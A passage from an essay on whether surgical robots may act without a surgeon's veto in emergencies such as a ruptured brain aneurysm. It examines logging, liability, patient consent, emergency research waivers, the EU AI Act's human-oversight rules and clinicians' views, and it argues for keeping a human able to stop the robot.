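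The robot should record its sensor data, the software version and thresholds in use, and what it did and when. Zijlstra and colleagues used records from external defibrillators to separate the devices' errors from the operators'. After the stroke, a record could show whether the image was poor, the software misread it or the catheter slipped, and so who should explain what happened. It would also protect the surgeon from being blamed for a failure they had little control over. It might not show why learned software misclassified a clear image, and it is of little use to the family if the manufacturer controls access to it.

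The robot should stop after its one task, report which vessel it has closed and hand control to a surgeon whom everyone knows to be in charge. The surgeon may then be able to correct a mistake, though not prevent it. She could deflate a balloon that the robot had used to block the branch, perhaps before the brain tissue died, but she could do very little about a glue that had hardened in the vessel. This is a further reason to prefer reversible steps, especially if the surgeon has no veto.

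The handover also needs a time limit and a second person. A surgeon who had no part in the decision must first work out what the robot did, and she may be treating another complication. In Calvert's framework, a remote supervisor can serve as a back-up if the people beside the machine lose control. For a hospital, a second specialist in the building would be simpler.

An independent review after each use would give designers and regulators the information to make deliberate changes, which Calvert calls "explicit distal updating". It would cover successful uses as well as harmful ones, because a robot can seal the right vessel for the wrong reason. Review restores active responsibility by making somebody look for faults before the next patient is hurt. The patient whose case is reviewed gets only an explanation.

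A single hospital would also learn slowly. At the rupture rate in Ismail and colleagues' series, a centre that treated 100 such aneurysms a year would see two or three ruptures, so hospitals would have to pool their records to detect a pattern. A robot that learns from its own cases would, after enough changes, no longer be the robot that the named people examined and authorised. The hospital would have to prevent it from changing between reviews, or renew the authorisation after every change.

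### Liability of the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer

Legal liability determines who must compensate the woman, and it does not always require fault. The rules for doctors and hospitals differ between countries, but a claim against a surgeon usually depends on negligence, meaning care that fell below the professional standard. The surgeon could hardly be negligent for failing to stop a robot she had no means of stopping. A court could still examine whether she should have switched on the emergency mode, positioned the catheter differently or taken over sooner.

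A hospital is commonly liable for its employees' negligence, and it may itself be at fault if it trained them badly, neglected maintenance or enabled the mode for unsuitable patients. Some legal systems also make hospitals liable without fault. In 2011, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during an operation in Besançon. French law made the public hospital liable for his injuries, and the court held that European product liability law permitted this no-fault liability, provided that the hospital could still seek compensation from the manufacturer. A similar rule would let the stroke patient claim against the hospital without having to find out whose mistake it was.

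In the European Union, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even without proof of negligence. Directive 2024/2853 keeps this rule for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 product liability directive. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, so the developer of the rupture detector could be liable alongside the company that built the robot.

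The woman would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she was injured and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after sale. The injury is plain, but the defect is debatable. Her lawyers could say that nobody expects a robot to close a healthy artery. The manufacturer could reply that every method of treating a rupture sometimes fails, and that this robot failed less often than surgeons do.

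Several rules in the directive would help her:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented a plausible claim, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not comply.
- It must also presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it is enough for her to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.
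- A manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise after sale from software updates under its control, or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

A manufacturer can generally escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for learned software with unforeseen faults. A hospital that substantially modified the robot outside the manufacturer's control, for example by retraining the detector on data from its own patients, might itself count as a manufacturer.

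The directive does not make it easier to prove that a surgeon or hospital was negligent. The European Commission proposed separate rules to help people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to harm them, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

In the United States, whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer could depend on how the robot reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery. The Supreme Court held that federal law barred his main claims under state law because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure. That protection does not generally extend to devices cleared through the easier route, which requires similarity to a product already on the market. A robot that sealed vessels without human approval would be so new that it might well need the demanding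 procedure. Its manufacturer could then be better protected from patients' lawsuits than the maker of an ordinary surgical robot.

Even a generous payment would leave some of the four gaps open. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules can solve the whole problem. Strict liability gives the manufacturer a financial reason to improve the robot, but the company can treat compensation as a running cost and settle without explaining anything. Criminal law adds little, since it usually requires knowledge, intention or serious carelessness by a particular person. If the woman's family want to know why the robot chose that branch and whether it could happen to someone else, they depend on the records and the review that the hospital arranged before she was treated.

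## What the rules on consent and human oversight allow

To switch on a robot's emergency mode, a hospital needs the patient's consent or a legal basis for proceeding without it, and the robot must comply with the rules on human oversight. An emergency can excuse doctors from asking for consent, but it is a much weaker excuse for not supervising the robot.

### Treatment without consent

A doctor normally needs a patient's consent before operating. American courts still cite *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) for this rule. In that judgment, Judge Benjamin Cardozo made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and needs surgery before anyone can obtain consent.

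The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, advises in its 2020 guidance that even in an emergency, doctors should presume that a conscious patient can decide, and ask her. If she cannot decide and they cannot find out what she wants, they may give treatment that is immediately necessary to save her life or prevent serious deterioration. They should choose the treatment that least restricts her rights and future choices. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors may treat such a patient without consent only if no surrogate, meaning someone entitled to decide for her, is available. Afterwards they should inform the patient or surrogate as soon as they can and seek consent for any further treatment.

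The exception applies when doctors do not know the patient's wishes, so it does not let them ignore a refusal they know about. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), an Ontario court upheld damages against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious woman after a road accident, even though the blood may have saved her life. The doctor knew she carried a card refusing transfusions on religious grounds. In England, an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment binds doctors if it is in writing, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if the patient's life is at risk.

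The emergency exception to consent lets clinicians treat a patient without her permission when waiting for it would be fatal. Supporters of the emergency mode could see this as a precedent for setting aside an important safeguard, but the exception removes only the need for permission. A clinician still has to judge that she is in danger and decide what she needs, and the emergency mode would remove that judgement too.

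The conditions for treating without consent also fit a surgeon in the operating room badly, because she can still decide. Doctors may treat a patient who is unable to decide, but they may not skip consent merely because the patient would need two minutes to think. They still ask a patient who is awake, though they may explain less and need a quicker answer. Applying the same rule to the surgeon's control would mean shortening her review, perhaps to the few seconds she needs to confirm that the patient is bleeding. A remote surgeon whose link to the robot has failed is the closest counterpart to an unconscious patient, because she cannot decide.

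The exception also covers only what is immediately necessary. If the surgeon could seal the vessel by hand just as well, the exception covers the repair but not the use of an unsupervised robot to do it.

### Consent before a planned operation

A patient waiting for aneurysm treatment can decide about the emergency mode beforehand, so her doctors have no reason to rely on the exception. On the standard consent form for the English health service, the patient accepts that the team will carry out additional procedures only if they are necessary to save her life or prevent serious harm. She can also list procedures that she does not want carried out without further discussion. The hospital cannot guarantee that a particular person will operate, but it promises that the person will have appropriate experience. A patient who signs the form has agreed to a different surgeon but not to a robot that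 acts without one, so the hospital should ask about the emergency mode separately.

How much she needs to know depends partly on the country. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would. Most people would surely want to know that a robot might operate on a vessel in their brain with nobody able to stop it.

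Ficuciello and colleagues also think that patients may need to know about the surgeon's power to override the robot. They expect this information to matter most when such robots are new and nobody has reliable statistics on how they behave. Patients might reasonably worry that the robot will do something unexpected and harmful. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that the surgeon can reassure them by explaining how she would stop the robot and by presenting data showing that such events are unlikely.

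Their own emergency proposal takes away the first reassurance, because the surgeon would have no power to stop the robot. The second would be missing too when hospitals first introduced the mode. Ficuciello and colleagues discuss consent immediately after they propose the exception, but they do not consider what a surgeon should tell a patient in that position. An honest explanation would have to cover at least the following:

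- which signs start the emergency mode, and what the robot may then do;
- whether the surgeon can stop it, and if not, why the hospital removed that power;
- how often the robot has acted correctly and by mistake, and whether those tests involved patients, animals or simulations;
- what the surgeon would do about a rupture if the mode were off;
- who will explain the robot's action afterwards and answer for it.

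A patient who has heard only that the robot recognises 95% of ruptures could change her mind if she also learned how often it makes mistakes. The hypothetical rupture detector gave 23 true alarms and 49 false ones in 1,000 treatments, so it would be about twice as likely to act on her by mistake as to respond to a real rupture.

Ficuciello and colleagues suggest bringing in the robotic engineer if the surgeon cannot answer a patient's questions about the robot. The engineer would help with questions about sensors and software, but the patient would still need a doctor to explain how likely her aneurysm is to burst and whether the mode is worth the risk for her.

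The patient must also have a real choice. She may want the robot to place the coils but refuse to let it act alone, so staff must be able to turn off the emergency mode for a single patient. Her refusal still binds them if she is bleeding under anaesthetic. Even if she consents to the emergency mode, the robot must comply with the law on medical devices and human oversight.

### Whether a trial could enrol patients without consent

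No robot has sealed a bleeding vessel in a patient on its own, so the first uses would be research, which has stricter rules than treatment. In 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration created an exception for emergency research. Its *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996) calls this a "narrow exception" to the duty to obtain consent from each participant. The current conditions are in *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, in the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations.

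An institutional review board, the committee that reviews research on people, must find that the study meets every condition, and a licensed physician who has no other part in the study must agree. The table shows how the main conditions apply to two groups of patients.

| Condition | Patient awaiting aneurysm treatment | Unconscious patient bleeding after an injury |
|---|---|---|
| The condition threatens life, and available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Arguable for a rupture, since specialists can treat it but patients often do poorly | Most plausible where no surgeon can arrive in time |
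| The patient cannot consent, and treatment must start before a representative could | True once she is under anaesthetic | Usually true |
| Researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants beforehand | Fails, because she has an appointment | Met |
| Animal and other preclinical studies support a direct benefit to participants | Not yet | Not yet |
| The risks are reasonable given the condition and the standard treatment | Depends on the robot's error rate | Depends on the robot's error rate |
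| The study could not practicably take place without the waiver | Probably fails | Probably met |

Researchers studying ruptures during aneurysm treatment can ask every patient for consent to the trial when the hospital discusses the operation with them, which it already has to do. The researchers might consider this wasteful, because at the 2.4% rupture rate in Ismail and colleagues' series they would need consent from about 42 patients for every rupture they could study, but it is practicable. The waiver would therefore not be available for the patients in Ficuciello and colleagues' example if the robot was already treating their aneurysm.

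The waiver suits trauma patients better, but the necessary evidence for using the robot on them is missing. The closest experiment, Fan and colleagues' test on a pig's spleen, did not measure whether the bleeding stopped. A review board would want to see the robot control bleeding in live animals first.

A study may meet the requirement about available treatments in one setting but not in another, as critics argued about a trial of PolyHeme, an artificial blood substitute. Under the emergency rule, ambulance crews gave PolyHeme to badly injured people, some of whom kept receiving it in hospital. Critics accepted that ambulances carried no blood, but objected that hospitals did and so already had a satisfactory treatment. A robot for wounded soldiers could face the same objection if researchers kept using it after the soldiers had reached a surgeon.

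If the robot itself identifies the emergency, a false alarm would enrol somebody who was in no danger and had not agreed to take part. The research rule waives consent only for people in a life-threatening situation, so a clinician would have to confirm the emergency before the robot treated anyone under the waiver. This is another reason to have a person declare the emergency.

The waiver also requires researchers to estimate from scientific evidence how long the treatment can wait, and to commit to trying to reach a representative of the patient within that time. If they cannot reach one, they must try, where feasible, to ask whether a family member objects. These efforts would almost always fail for a repair that has to start within seconds. Other protections would still work. Researchers must consult the communities from which participants will come, publish their plans beforehand and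 their results afterwards, and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. They must also arrange to tell each participant or her family, as early as possible, that she was included and can leave the study. By then she could refuse further tests, but she could not undo the repair.

The trial would need its own application to the Food and Drug Administration, even if the agency had already allowed another study of the same robot. If a review board refuses approval because the study fails the conditions or raises other ethical concerns, the sponsor must promptly tell the agency. It must also promptly tell any other board asked to review a substantially equivalent study, so it cannot hide the refusal when it tries another hospital.

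The conditions do not specifically require a surgeon to keep a veto. A review board could still insist on one, because it has to judge whether the risks are reasonable, and a stop button lowers some of them. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has a comparable rule that lets investigators obtain consent after an emergency intervention. That rule is stricter about risk, since the study may pose only minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment. A study of a new robot that nobody could stop would have great difficulty meeting that condition.

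Researchers could begin with aneurysm patients who consent and surgeons who can stop the robot. The results would give a review board some of the evidence it needs before allowing a trial on people who cannot consent.

### What the European Union's AI Act requires

Separately from the rules on patient consent, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include most medical devices with AI. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online version of the provision as amended in July 2026, contains no exception for medical emergencies.

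The article requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people who oversee it must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
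- interpret its output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list requires that the surgeon understand the robot and be able to stop it, but not that a person approve each action in advance. A robot could therefore start sealing a vessel at once and still comply. The article requires prior confirmation for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance from features such as their faces. Two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. Legislators could have required a similar check for surgical robots, but did not.

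Removing the veto is much harder to reconcile with the article, which specifically mentions a stop button. The article's only stated exception lets some police, border and asylum authorities skip the two-person check. The legislators could have written an exception for emergency treatment too, but they did not.

A manufacturer could reply that oversight must be "appropriate and proportionate" and suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. If trials showed that hurried surgeons who pressed the button caused more deaths than they prevented, a button would work against the article's aim of protecting health. The manufacturer might add that the surgeon exercises oversight beforehand, when she decides whether to switch on the emergency mode for a particular patient.

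This is a serious argument, but it probably fails for a robot that nobody can influence once it starts. The basic duty to make effective oversight possible applies while the system is in use, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" do not qualify it. A recital, one of the introductory passages that help courts interpret the Act, also counts against the manufacturer. In the version reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that a system responds to its human operator and has built-in limits it cannot override. Confining the robot to one marked vessel would provide such a limit but would not make the robot responsive to the surgeon.

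The requirement for a "safe state" also weakens one argument against the veto, that stopping halfway through a repair could be more dangerous than finishing it. The manufacturer could design the stop button to make the robot keep a balloon inflated across the leak, rather than freeze or withdraw, while the surgeon decides what to do next.

### When the duty applies to surgical robots

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires human oversight, for medical devices. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Until then, a surgical robot has to satisfy medical device law but not Article 14.

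Besides a delay, industry groups had lobbied for device makers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a law firm's note from before the final adoption. The European Parliament had proposed a similar change. The final amendment moves machinery to such a system but keeps medical devices under both sets of rules. A device counts as high-risk if it must undergo an outside assessment before sale and either is an AI system or has one as a safety component. A robot that repaired blood vessels by itself would almost certainly meet this test.

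Device makers may still get some relief. The amendment requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit duties under the AI Act because product law already gives equal or better protection. These limits could cover Article 14, but they must not reduce the overall level of protection, so they could more easily remove duplicate paperwork than the requirement for a stop button. A separate proposal from December 2025 would make medical device law the main framework for devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. If legislators adopt it, the rules for an emergency mode may depend on what device law then requires.

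The amendment also lets manufacturers keep selling a robot model without meeting the new duties if they lawfully sold at least one unit before 2 August 2028 and the design does not change significantly. Adding an emergency mode later would presumably count as a significant change, but a robot that already had the mode when it was first sold could remain exempt from Article 14 for years. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include robots built for some public hospitals, must still comply by 2 August 2030.

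### Statements by parliaments and medical bodies

The European Parliament took a stricter position in its 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It endorsed the "supervised autonomy" of surgical robots, under which a human surgeon always makes the initial treatment plan and the final decision to carry it out. The resolution rules out an emergency mode in which the robot chooses its own strategy, even if the surgeon has a stop button. A surgeon who had approved a detailed plan for one vessel before the operation might argue that she had already made the final decision. The resolution requested legislation and does not bind hospitals. Article 14, which will bind manufacturers, is less strict because it protects the surgeon's power to intervene without reserving every decision for her.

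In its 2025 statement on AI, the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, also supports keeping a physician in the loop. That could mean that a physician approves the robot's action, holds a stop button or, on a generous reading, switches on the mode beforehand, so the phrase does not settle the dispute about emergencies.

Lenworth Jacobs, who directs a trauma institute in Connecticut, discusses autonomous surgery in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (2026), published in the *Bulletin* of the American College of Surgeons. He argues that patients must understand who or what is operating, what could go wrong and who is accountable. He draws on his own major surgery, when seeing the surgeon immediately before and after the operation comforted him. He also worries that systems that record a robot's movements and operating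 times could reward speed over safety, when patients care about the outcome. An emergency mode should also be judged by the outcome, because a faster repair is better only if the patient does better.

The article is a personal opinion and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily reflect the College's views. Jacobs does not discuss whether a robot might act alone in an emergency, and he overstates what robots can do. He writes that robots have removed gallbladders autonomously, but Kim and colleagues' robot performed one phase of that operation on pig organs outside the body. He also writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached level 4, but Lee and colleagues found no cleared robot above level 3. A surgeon who repeated these claims while seeking consent could mislead a patient about how much evidence supports the emergency mode.

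### What clinicians think

*Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot* (İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay, 2026) reports interviews with ten experts about a proposed gynaecological robot that would enter the womb through the cervix to remove polyps or block the fallopian tubes. Nobody had built a prototype, so the participants judged drawings and a description. They often called continuous supervision by a physician essential. One gynaecologist said a robot should never make critical clinical decisions without a physician's approval.

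Another gynaecologist thought that full autonomy could be risky when unexpected complications arise. Ficuciello and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite, that a complication such as sudden bleeding might be a reason to let the robot proceed alone. Both views can be right about different complications, because a robot might deal well with a rupture its developers had prepared it for but badly with one they had not imagined.

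The interviews are weak evidence against the emergency exception, because the proposed robot's design already ruled it out. A physician would have to approve every irreversible step, such as cutting tissue, and could pause or withdraw the robot at any time. An unexpected finding or safety concern would immediately interrupt the autonomous work. The researchers explained this design before the interviews, so the experts may partly have been endorsing what they had just been told. Both procedures are normally planned, and none of the six main questions covered an emergency in which waiting for the physician would harm the patient.

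The study also has problems of size and method. The interviews averaged about 20 minutes, and the researchers took notes instead of recording them. The article reports two anaesthetists among the participants, but its participant table lists none, and some of the professions given for quoted participants also do not match the table. İnam and colleagues acknowledge that their group was too small to represent each profession and that they interviewed no patients.

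To learn whether patients would accept the exception, researchers would have to describe the emergency to them and give figures for both kinds of error. Someone who rejects "a robot operating without a surgeon" might accept a robot that inflates a balloon in a burst artery while the surgeon watches. She might change her mind again if she learned how often the robot would inflate the balloon when no artery had burst, or that the surgeon could not stop it.
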